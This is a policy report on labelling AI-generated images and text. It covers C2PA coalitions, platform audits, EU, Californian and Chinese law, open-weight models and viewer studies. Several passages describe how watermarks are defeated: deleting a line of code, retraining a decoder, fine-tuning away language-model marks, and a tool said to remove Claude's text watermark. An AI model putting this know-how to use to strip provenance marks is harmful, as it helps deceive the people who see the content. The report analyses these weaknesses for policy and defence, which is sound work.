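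In August 2026 the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he said could remove Claude's text watermark. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, concludes that the tool doesn't put Anthropic in breach of the AI Act. Under the EU's Code, signatories should plan for plausible threats and are encouraged to keep their assessments up to date, but they are not expected to defeat every attacker. Edwards also finds nothing in the Act that forbids Meyer from offering the tool, since the marking duty binds only providers, but he may have broken Anthropic's terms of service.

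Edwards is more worried about how other people will use the marks. Lawyers will point to removal tools whenever a missing watermark is inconvenient for their client, and a platform's moderation software might treat a mark as a sign of deception. Honest text that Claude had only translated would then look suspicious, while text from a fraudster who had removed the mark would pass.

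## From the generator to the screen: industry coalitions, platforms and audits

Suppose the reader who copies the flood picture to Instagram saves the newspaper's file instead of taking a screenshot. A stranger on Instagram will see a label only if the image generator put a mark in the file, the mark is still there when the reader uploads it, and Instagram looks for that kind of mark and displays a notice. Otherwise, the stranger sees what looks like an ordinary photograph of a flood.

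Many platforms read a file's metadata and then delete it, partly because metadata can reveal private details such as where somebody took a photograph. The platform may still show a label, but anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere passes on a file without the metadata.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms by posting a video from Sora, OpenAI's video app, with Content Credentials attached. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube showed a disclosure, which viewers had to open the description to see, and it read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. The result suggests that stripping credentials was normal practice, though a single video can't establish how often platforms label AI content.

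*Drowning in AI Slop* found that most of the metadata was still missing from its test posts when they were downloaded a year later, in September 2026, although Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect those companies' marks. TikTok did better than the other platforms. It wrote its own AI label into the metadata of files it had labelled, partly in C2PA's format, so that another platform could read it.

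### The coalition behind Content Credentials

Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, formed a coalition called C2PA in 2021 to develop what became Content Credentials. C2PA is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technical work. C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven steering committee members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Google joined in February 2024 and Meta seven months later. TikTok moved up from ordinary membership in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

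The committee therefore includes the owners of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, as well as several of the biggest providers of image generators. The main company missing is X, which belonged to the coalition as Twitter until Elon Musk bought it.

According to C2PA (2025), companies join the steering committee by invitation and the general membership by application, while the contributor level is open. The Joint Development Foundation's membership agreement lets steering members sit on the committee and in every working group. General members can join only the working groups, and contributors can join the groups assigned to them. These rights allow companies to help write the standard, but using it is a separate decision. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) describes separate legal agreements, then still being prepared, for companies whose products create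 or check credentials.

A seat on the committee does not guarantee that a company will attach Content Credentials or act on them. In March 2026, eighteen months after Meta joined, Indicator found no Content Credentials on images and videos from meta.ai. In September, the Meta AI image tested for *Drowning in AI Slop* had ordinary metadata that identified it as AI-generated, but still no C2PA record. TikTok, which had joined the committee eight weeks earlier, labelled neither of the two OpenAI files in the test, although both carried valid credentials.

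C2PA measures its own success by its reach, counting more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. But Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped build the coalition, told Indicator in 2025 that "display on platforms is inconsistent", because platforms sometimes read the data for internal purposes and don't show it to users.

Google's SynthID watermark can outlast a C2PA record, but checking for it requires Google's detector. In the September test, images from Google, OpenAI and the video company Runway carried both the watermark and a C2PA record. None of the four platforms tested named SynthID among the signals it uses for labelling, though YouTube also has an internal system that it doesn't explain. If platforms routinely checked for the watermark, they could still label many images that lose their metadata.

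### Why voluntary marking lagged

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Bram Rijsbosch and two colleagues at Maastricht University measured how common voluntary marking was in 2025. They asked each of 50 popular image generators for "A PhD student" and for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or a flood in Maastricht if the generator refused to draw Trump. They then searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and known watermarks, and read the providers' documentation and code.

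The 19 generators that marked their images (38%) were mostly the big ones. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own model in their own app marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Twelve of the 19 relied at least partly on metadata. The true figure could be higher than 38%, because undisclosed watermarks may have been missed, or lower, because the count includes generators that marked only some of their images.

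Nine generators (18%) added a visible label. Five of them let users turn it off or pay to remove it, and the study treats only the other four (8%) as having adequate labelling.

Adding a line of metadata is cheap, so cost doesn't explain these results. Customers often want pictures without any sign of AI, and some smaller companies used this to sell subscriptions. Marks also got lost between model developers and app makers. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied watermarking code with some of their models, but the researchers found no watermark in images from many apps built on those models. Large companies had their own reasons to mark images. Many also ran a search engine or social network that they didn't want to fill with unidentified AI pictures, and training on AI output can make models worse.

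OpenAI had the opposite incentive with text. It shelved a plan to watermark ChatGPT's writing in 2024, after the survey in which almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. If only one company marks its text, it bears the whole loss of customers, while everybody who reads text online shares the benefit. It is therefore rational for each company to wait for the others, even if they would all prefer that every company marked its text.

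A law requiring all rivals to watermark their output should remove part of that obstacle. A student who leaves ChatGPT because of the watermark gains nothing if Claude and Gemini have one too. But some of the 30% probably dislike any mark, and they may still write more themselves or look for a tool outside the law's reach.

OpenAI's decision to watermark text by default only in the EU fits this reasoning, since the commercial objection gave way only where the law required a watermark. The objection was never as strong for images, since most of the leading generators marked theirs before any law required it. A legal duty to mark images matters more for the many small apps, which had no commercial reason to mark theirs.

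### What the audits found

Four sets of tests measured how often platforms label AI content that somebody uploads without trying to hide its origin:

| Test | What the testers uploaded | What platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One post |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from three companies' tools, on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
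| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | 17 files from ten generators, in 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%) |

Labelling has improved, although the tests used different generators and platforms. In October 2025 Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app generator. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Google told The Washington Post that adoption "will take time". By March every platform except Instagram had improved, but the results still depended partly on which device Indicator used to upload the content.

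Many of the March failures came from mismatched formats. Meta AI wrote its AI notice in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put theirs inside C2PA records and used different versions of the standard. As far as IPTC could tell, Instagram read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn read only C2PA. LinkedIn therefore missed Meta's pictures, although Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, both sat on the committee that runs the standard. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that every generator write the notice in both places.

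The September test shows that a platform's labelling can improve or worsen within six months. In March, Instagram labelled only 14% of the images from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, it labelled all five files from the same three companies. Five files are a small sample, but a change that large is unlikely to be luck. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September.

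| Platform | What creators had to label in August 2026 | September uploads labelled | Labels visible without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes and people | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No explicit duty | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The last column is based on labels from a larger collection of public posts, not from the uploads. It matters because the effective norm counts only labels that an ordinary viewer would see. Seven of the 36 labels in the upload test, six of them on Instagram, appear to have been visible only in the post's description. Excluding these seven labels lowers the overall rate from 61% to 49%, and Instagram's from 82% to 47%.

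Meta's figures suggest that few people would open a description to look for an AI label. *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that Meta's "AI info" label appeared more than a trillion times on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, and that people tapped it or otherwise acted on it about 60 million times. That is roughly once in 17,000 views, even though the label was already on the screen.

A mark that satisfies one country's law is of little use on a foreign platform that doesn't check for it. In September, platforms labelled every upload from Google's Gemini, but four of the eleven from Kling and HappyHorse, whose files carried a metadata field called AIGC that matches China's labelling standard.

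#### Posts in the wild

Because untouched test files are easier to label than most of what people post, the same researchers collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined a random 500 by hand. They classed 75 as deepfakes under the European Commission's guidelines. Searches on risky subjects such as war, storms, police and politicians had turned up 43 of the deepfakes, and only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried a platform's label. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

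With so few posts, the true rate for such searches could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and even the top of that range is far below the 80% that the effective norm requires. The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so the most convincing ones may be missing. The audit covered four platforms, one too few to decide whether that norm has been met, but it drew on more generators than Indicator's March test and is the only one of the four audits that looked at what people actually post.

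Labelling was better for AI content of all kinds. Of the 141 posts that the researchers classed as AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 58% had a platform label or a visible notice in the picture. Some of those notices were only a small Gemini symbol in a corner, which many viewers would not recognise.

Advertising may be much worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. Its software flagged 3,379 of roughly 37,000 files as containing AI media. Of the flagged files, 70% looked realistic and only two disclosed AI use. The company has an interest in alarming numbers, and its software will have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 3% of all the files, about 1,100 of the 3,379 would be false alarms, which would still leave more than 2,000 files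 with AI media.

#### Checking without a label

A viewer who sees no label could turn to a detector, but it may not work. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked thirteen companies whose generators each had at least a million monthly users. The companies included Google, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. In 243 tests, only one of six detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

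Some of the seven companies without a detector may have broken California's law, which already required one. Fewer companies should lack a detector now that California accepts shared tools, but shared tools won't help if they miss as many images as the tools Indicator tested.

### Where the labels get lost

A simple calculation shows how the steps combine. Suppose generators mark 80% of AI images, 70% of those marks survive until the platform checks the file, and platforms label 60% of the images that still have a mark:

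0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336

About a third of the images reach viewers with a label, although every step works more often than it fails. Fixing one step completely has a different effect depending on the step:

| Improvement | Share of AI images that arrive labelled |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Generators mark every image | 42% |
| Every mark survives | 48% |
| Platforms label every marked image | 56% |
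| All three steps reach 93% | 80% |

Fixing the weakest step raises the total most, because fixing any step completely divides the total by that step's current rate. Platform labelling is the weakest step here, and fixing it would raise the total from 33.6% to 56% (0.336 / 0.60). No single fix would bring the total to 80%. If platforms still labelled only 60% of marked images, the total would be 60% even if every generator marked its images and every mark survived.

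These percentages are illustrative, but the September uploads give real figures for two of the steps. Fifteen of the 17 files (88%) had a machine-readable mark when they left the generator, and the two without one both came from the company Luma. Excluding Luma's files, platforms labelled 34 of 52 marked uploads (65%), close to the assumed 60%. These files had not been cropped, edited or copied from anywhere.

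No audit has measured how many marks survive ordinary use, but the 43 deepfakes on risky subjects found on platforms allow a rough estimate. If all of them had arrived with marks like those on the test files, platforms should have labelled about 28, but they labelled only 14. Roughly half of these deepfakes seem to have lost their marks before upload or never had any. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and its mix of platforms and generators differed from that of the test files.

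Reading marks better would therefore help platforms most with honest posts, such as an advertiser's AI-generated landscape. For deceptive posts, the loss of marks before upload matters at least as much, because the platform can then only guess from how the picture looks or rely on the uploader.

On Instagram and TikTok, creators themselves had added roughly 40% of the labels in the larger collection of posts. If marks supplied the other 60%, the example's 34% would rise to 56% with creators' labels included. But the people who declare their AI pictures are mostly not the people the laws are meant to address.

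The platform's step is probably also the easiest to fix, because a few companies control it and the formats are public. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. That criticism is fair when a committee member fails to read a file's valid credentials, but too harsh in the harder cases, where the mark is gone. California's platform duty, which begins in January, addresses this step, while the EU's AI Act leaves it to other laws.

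### Real photographs with AI labels

Platforms can also mislabel real photographs as AI-generated. Meta began to label AI content in May 2024 on the advice of its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions. The board had considered an altered video of President Biden and recommended labelling misleading media instead of removing it.

Meta applied its first label, "Made with AI", to anything whose metadata contained an industry-standard sign of AI. Many tools in Adobe Photoshop add that sign even if 99% of the picture is untouched (PetaPixel, *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash*, 2024). A former White House photographer found the label on a picture he had taken on film some forty years earlier.

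In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" but kept labelling the same pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). That September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that people had only edited with AI. This spared photographers some embarrassment, but it also hid the label on harmful edits. If the newspaper had started from a real photograph of the market square and used AI to add the water, Instagram could have treated the result as an edit.

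The problem hasn't gone away. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reports users' complaints that the label appeared on photographs whose backgrounds they had removed in Canva, a design program, but not on obvious AI pictures. These complaints don't show how common the mistake is. The audits don't either, because they mostly used uploads of AI content and counted missing labels rather than wrong ones.

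*Drowning in AI Slop* reports that a platform's AI label appeared on five of the roughly 320 posts that the researchers judged to be real or could not classify. The researchers suspect that they missed some very good fakes, but even if all five labels were wrong, the error rate would be about 1.5%. That is low for one viewer scrolling through a feed, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of posts it would mean millions of mislabelled photographs.

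Creators have often had little recourse against automatic labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found three (TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube) that stressed that users could not remove these labels, and only one of the three offered an appeal. YouTube has since improved its rule by letting creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, which can be wrong, but not labels based on more reliable evidence, such as the file's own credentials. This allows YouTube to label unmarked fakes without permanently mislabelling real content, although dishonest creators can remove the labels too.

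### Meta's new penalty

The Oversight Board returned to the subject in March 2026, writing that "Meta must do more to address the proliferation of deceptive AI-generated content," as quoted in eMarketer's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. Weatherbed's *Meta’s deepfake moderation isn’t good enough, says Oversight Board* reports that the Board also found Meta's methods for identifying deepfakes were not robust enough and asked the company to expand its labelling, including with C2PA.

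Meta responded to the wider problem on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's grace period for older generators ended. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that creators on Instagram and Facebook must now label realistic AI images, which were previously exempt, as well as video and audio. Cartoons and minor edits are exempt. If Meta detects a post that lacks a required label, it will stop recommending the post to people who don't follow the account, and repeat offenders can lose recommendations for the whole account.

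Instagram's rule gives honest creators a better reason to disclose. Instagram says that a label won't itself reduce a post's reach, and it now warns people before they publish a file that contains signs of AI (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). A creator who forgot the label will probably add it then. Someone who has stripped the marks from a fake gets no warning, and loses reach only if the post is caught by Instagram's other methods, which the company admits don't catch everything.

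The penalty also makes mistakes more harmful. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators ask for a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). A photographer whose real picture Instagram mistook for AI previously faced mainly an embarrassing label, but she can now lose most of her potential audience while she waits for the review, and a news photograph may be worthless by the time she wins.

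## Open-weight models and the limits of the law's reach

Platforms can detect a mark only if someone has added one. When a user makes the flood picture with ChatGPT or Gemini, the provider's computers generate it and can mark it before the user receives it. With an open-weight model, the user can make the same picture on a computer at home. The developer published the model's parameters months or years earlier and never finds out that the picture exists.

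### Who controls the marking step

An open-weight image model is a file of numbers that other software must load and run. That software usually adds the watermark or metadata after the model produces a picture. Whoever runs the software can delete the code that does this. Fernandez and colleagues, who developed the Stable Signature watermark, noted that disabling a single line of code was enough to remove the watermark from Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator.

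People can also produce unmarked output without meaning to. Diffusers, a widely used software library from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, can watermark pictures from the Stable Diffusion XL model, but by default it does so only if the user has installed an extra package.

The same developer's models can therefore produce marked pictures on one service and unmarked pictures on another. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* found a watermark in pictures from DreamStudio, an app by Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion. It found none in pictures from three Stable Diffusion models that visitors could try on Hugging Face's website, or from two versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1. Two of the ten Hugging Face systems in the study marked at least some of their pictures.

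### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can instead alter the model's parameters so that it produces marked output, which leaves no line of code to delete. Many image generators first build a picture in compressed form, then use a component called the decoder to turn it into pixels. For Stable Signature, Fernandez and colleagues retrained the decoder so that every picture it produces carries the mark. People who customise an image model often leave the decoder alone, so the mark can survive their changes, but they can also swap in an unmarked decoder. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Yuepeng Hu and colleagues removed the mark by training the decoder further, and the pictures still looked good.

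Watermarks in language models have a similar weakness. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Chenchen Gu and colleagues trained models to write watermarked text without outside software. The models stopped producing the watermark after further training on ordinary text, because such training makes a model's output resemble the new examples, which have no watermark. A company that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style could therefore erase the watermark by accident. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing methods against common changes, such as fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another, and concluded that the methods were not durable.

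The most hopeful result comes from *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), in which Miranda Christ and colleagues hid a mark in a language model by making small changes to its parameters. When they tried to remove the mark by adding random changes, the model's text became worthless before the detection rate fell to 50%. However, adding random changes is a different test from retraining the model on good text.

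Even a fragile watermark in a model's weights would improve on the usual arrangement, because it would stay in place if the user did nothing. It would therefore catch casual users, though determined ones would still evade it.

### Who is responsible for a missing mark

The EU's marking duty applies to AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. It becomes a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. California and China draw the line elsewhere, so the same person can have a duty in one place and none in another:

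| Who | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who only releases weights | No duty to mark | Probably a provider, with a duty to mark | Probably none without a public service |
| Company that builds an app on them | Must mark output | Must mark images, video and audio | Must mark output and label what could mislead |
| Person who fine-tunes and republishes | Must mark if the result is a complete system on the market | Probably a provider, however small | Probably none without a public service |
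| Private user at home | None | None | Must declare and label AI content when posting it |

The entries marked "probably" are readings of the laws' wording, which courts have yet to test.

#### The developer

The European Commission encourages developers to build marking into models released without an app, but does not require it. If the developer also runs an app, the duty to mark output covers the app. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce "systemic" risks, and the Commission suggests that marking can be one way to do so. Most downloadable image generators are probably too small for that rule to apply.

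The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. By March 2026, the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) only encouraged developers to add marks at the model level. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the final version also only encourages this, whereas the first draft would have imposed hard obligations on developers who signed.

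The open-source movement has raised a practical objection to any stronger requirement. Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, questioned in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines* (2026) whether open-source models could feasibly implement marking, and thought it was enough that the requirement applies only when somebody places a model on the market. The objection is fair for permanent marks, because marks in the weights survive retraining poorly. It is weaker against a duty to publish a model with marking switched on, which takes a developer very little effort.

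California's law appears to cover the developer, because its rule on hosting sites treats publishing weights as a way of distributing a generative AI system. The law is less clear about what the developer has to do. Supplying marking code with the weights might be enough, or a court might ask whether the pictures people make with the model are marked.

California's licence rules fit open-weight models badly. The 2024 Act told providers to require licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to mark its output. Providers must now warn or cut off a licensee that disables the mark. But the Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight developers use, grants irrevocable copyright permission to people who follow its terms, and those terms don't mention marking. A developer could write a stricter licence, although a downloaded model would keep working after the licence ended.

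#### The app company

A company that builds an app on open weights is a provider in the EU. It may rely on a mark that the model's developer built in, but the European Commission holds it responsible for showing that the mark meets the legal standard. The law firm William Fry concludes in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that such companies need warranties and evidence from their suppliers. A paying customer can negotiate for these, but open licences such as Apache and MIT supply the model "as is", without a warranty. The app company therefore has to test the mark itself or add its own. Adding one is easy because the company runs the software.

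Regulators will have more trouble finding these companies than deciding what the law requires of them. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* found that only 3 of the 40 image generators it examined outside Hugging Face had a provider based in an EU country. The AI Act covers foreign companies too, but a regulator in Madrid would struggle to enforce it against an app maker with no office or assets in Europe. The regulator could still put pressure on the app stores.

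In the same study, when outside apps disclosed whose model they used, it was almost always one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If those two companies supplied marking that worked by default, many small apps would inherit it without their developers having to think about the law.

#### The person who fine-tunes and republishes

According to the European Commission, someone who retrains an existing generator and releases it under their own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the original provider stays responsible for the original. This applies to complete systems. A hobbyist who uploads only a fine-tuned model file has published a component, and Article 50's marking requirement does not cover components. A hobbyist who publishes a complete free app might also argue that the app is not on the market under the Act, because publishing it is not a commercial activity.

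The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models don't fill this gap. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify such a model take on its developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's *Recital 89* says makers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models should not be subject to duties meant for the AI supply chain.

A website that lets visitors try a model in their browser adds the interface that turns a model into a system. On Hugging Face, the site supplies this interface, while the model's owner controls the model and can change the settings. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* argues that Hugging Face could count as both provider and deployer in some of these cases, even though it does not control the model.

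Since California dropped its threshold of a million monthly users, a hobbyist in the state who publishes a fine-tuned image generator probably has the same marking duty as Google, but prosecutors are unlikely to spend much time on such cases.

#### The private user

If the reader makes the flood picture at home and posts it on Instagram for fun, it is possible that nobody has broken EU law. The developer released only a model, somebody else published the interface, and the reader combined them for personal use. A picture covered by the private-use exemption is still supposed to carry the provider's mark, but here there may be no provider to add it.

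The exemption does not cover people who regularly make money from fakes, because the European Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person an economic benefit as professional. A man who lives off advertising on invented disaster videos is therefore a deployer and must label them. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* describes a narrower exemption, which would not cover content that could influence public debate. The Commission's July guidelines do not include this condition in their example of a private person who spreads deepfakes on social media.

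Of the three, only China requires private users to act. But when content has no metadata, the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own guess. China's ban on tools for removing labels may not help either, because it doesn't clearly cover a model that never adds a label.

### What developers and hosts do in practice

The European Commission's November list of the Code's signatories includes five companies that have released open weights: Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Meta, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Hugging Face, Tencent, Stability AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it.

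A signatory's commitments cover its own services more firmly than the weights it gives away. For example, pictures from Black Forest Labs' paid online service for FLUX.2, released in November 2025, carry signed C2PA metadata. The open version comes with sample code that adds a watermark, but people who download it can leave the watermark out. According to IPTC, signatories' terms and conditions must also forbid users to strip metadata from AI content. Black Forest Labs can suspend an online customer who does this, but it can't see what people do with a downloaded copy.

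The Chinese developer DeepSeek labels output in its own chatbot, as Chinese law requires, but has released major models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use and does not require output to be labelled. Alibaba released its image model Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0, which does not require labelling either. A foreign company can use these models in a product that doesn't label its output without breaking the licence, although it may break the law where it sells the product.

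Hosting sites are the obvious place to enforce labelling rules because there are few of them and most downloads pass through them. In January, California will begin to ban them from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. Read literally, the ban could stop Californians from downloading most existing open-weight image models, since few add marks without other software. Under a more lenient reading, a model would comply if its published code adds them. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models and can't test them all by hand, and a site that never tests a model may be able to say it didn't know the marks were missing. A complaint from a researcher or prosecutor would remove that excuse. The Act's $5,000 daily penalty also appears not to cover hosting sites, since it names only providers, large platforms and device makers.

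Experience with another kind of model suggests that hosts can act quickly, but that users then move elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models that had been on Civitai. A duty on hosts would make unmarked models harder to find, but it wouldn't remove copies that people already have.

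### How much AI content comes from open-weight models

There is no reliable current figure for how many AI images people make at home with open-weight models. In August 2023 the stock-image company Everypixel estimated that people had made more than 15 billion AI images in about a year, around 80% of them with tools based on Stable Diffusion. That estimate is a poor guide to home use because it includes commercial apps built on the model, which can label their output.

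The market has also changed. In March 2025, users of ChatGPT, a closed product, made more than 700 million images in the first week after OpenAI introduced a new image generator. A launch week is unusually busy, but that is almost three times the weekly output of all Stable Diffusion tools two years earlier, which works out at about 240 million from Everypixel's figures. The open-weight share of all AI images is probably well below 80% today, and the share that people make on their own computers is smaller still.

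Roughly half of the 43 deepfake images on risky subjects in *Drowning in AI Slop* seem to have reached platforms without a mark. Open-weight models can't account for all of those, because screenshots and re-saving also destroy marks. But the unmarked share may have been higher, because creators add some labels themselves. A reasonable guess is that open-weight models produced at most half of this small sample.

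The unmarked share limits what platforms can achieve by reading marks. Suppose people post 1,000 AI images, of which 900 are harmless and 100 deceptive. Unmarked open-weight models made 10% of the harmless images and 50% of the deceptive ones:

| | Harmless | Deceptive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images posted | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Made without a mark | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Most that platforms can label from marks | 810 | 50 | 860 |
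| Ceiling | 90% | 50% | 86% |

These shares are assumptions, but if they hold, platforms can label at most 86% of AI images by reading marks. To reach the 80% that the effective norm requires, they would have to label 800 of the 860 marked images, or 93%. At the 65% rate that platforms managed for marked test files in September, they would label 559, or 56% of the total. If more than 20% of AI images had no mark, platforms couldn't reach the norm by reading marks alone, and would also need honest disclosure from uploaders or correct guesses about which unmarked images were AI-generated.

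Open-weight models affect the practical norm much less, because it is measured only by the ten most used generators. Most of those probably run on a company's own computers, and the number of people who run other generators at home isn't counted.

### Does the escape of bad actors make labels useless?

These facts give critics of labelling a good argument. People who want to deceive can choose free tools that leave no mark, and even a perfect law would not remove Stable Diffusion from the computers that already have it. Labels therefore end up mostly on harmless pictures, and viewers who grow used to seeing them may mistake an unlabelled fake for a photograph.

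The example above shows when the critics would be right. If people also see 2,000 real photographs alongside the 1,000 AI images, 3.3% of everything they see is deceptive. If platforms label all 860 marked images, 2,140 pictures remain unlabelled and 50 of them (2.3%) are deceptive, so an unlabelled picture is somewhat safer to believe than a picture was before labelling. But if 80 of the 100 deceptive images came from unmarked models instead of 50, there would be 2,170 unlabelled pictures, and 80 of them (3.7%) would be deceptive. A viewer who took the missing label as reassurance would then be mistaken, because unlabelled pictures would be slightly more likely to be deceptive than pictures in general were before labelling began.

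In both versions, a missing label is good evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated, because AI pictures make up a third of everything posted but only 7% or 8% of unlabelled pictures. A missing label is much weaker evidence that the picture isn't a deliberate fake. The dispute is about how many deceivers avoid tools that mark their output.

The clearest evidence that open-weight models limit the law's reach comes from sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, warned that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline with no chance of detection. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times.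 Some could be made with as few as 20 pictures of the target.

Those findings strongly support controlling such models, but they have little bearing on labels, which could not have prevented this kind of harm. Labels can reduce harms such as false news pictures and political fakes, but these are the harms with the least evidence of a move to open-weight models.

Harmful content also comes from mainstream apps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok runs on its owner's computers, so users didn't need to download a model or own an expensive graphics card. People who misuse AI often use the easiest tool available.

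That supports the opposing view that marking images from mainstream apps is worthwhile even if some users escape it, because most people use those apps. Marking gives viewers information about most AI pictures and makes deception slightly harder, because a deceiver has to find another tool or remove the mark. However, the share of pictures labelled is a poor measure of the harm prevented. If 100 of 1,000 AI images are deceptive, labelling 50 of those and 810 of the harmless ones covers 86% of all the images but misses half of the deceptive ones.

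On present evidence, the supporters have the better case for marking the output of mainstream apps, but the critics are right that a missing mark doesn't prove a picture is real. Governments can act on both points by enforcing the duty against large providers and app companies without telling the public to treat unmarked pictures as real. The critics' case would become much stronger if investigators traced a large sample of political fakes and scams and found that four in five came from models that don't mark their output.

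## What labels do to the people who see them

Suppose Instagram does put a label on the flood picture. To benefit from the label, the stranger has to notice it, doubt that the flood happened, hesitate before sharing the picture and disregard the picture when she forms an opinion about the town. Labels are fairly good at making people doubt what a picture shows, but much worse at stopping the picture from influencing them. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which paid participants view mock posts, probably more attentively than they would in a feed.

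### Whether people notice

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article about protests in California. Some saw a news agency's photograph and others a closely matched AI image, with or without a line underneath giving its source. Without that line, 47% of those who saw the photograph thought it was AI-generated, compared with 46% of those who saw the AI image. More people recognised the AI image when it was labelled, but crediting the agency only reduced the share who thought the real photograph was AI-generated to 43%. The researchers suspect that many people didn't look at the line.

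Some people have trouble finding labels. In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), blind and low-vision users often missed a one-line label that sighted users praised for its clarity, because the pages were hard to navigate with a screen reader. One participant using a phone wanted a label to stay still instead of rotating with other text.

Experiments usually avoid this problem by making the label impossible to miss. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed the label alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and they caution that real labels may work less well. The results below therefore mostly show how labels can affect people who have read them.

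### Whether people believe the content less

The largest of these studies tested labels on pictures that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans a post containing one of these pictures, with or without a label, and later asked whether they believed its claim. Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. Both effects are small, and the experiments ran in late 2023, when people had seen fewer AI pictures.

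A more recent German experiment found a similar effect. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, half real photographs and half AI images (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). When a post was labelled "AI-generated", belief that the pictured event had happened fell by 0.27 SD, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most viewers who believed a fake would therefore still partly believe it after reading the label.

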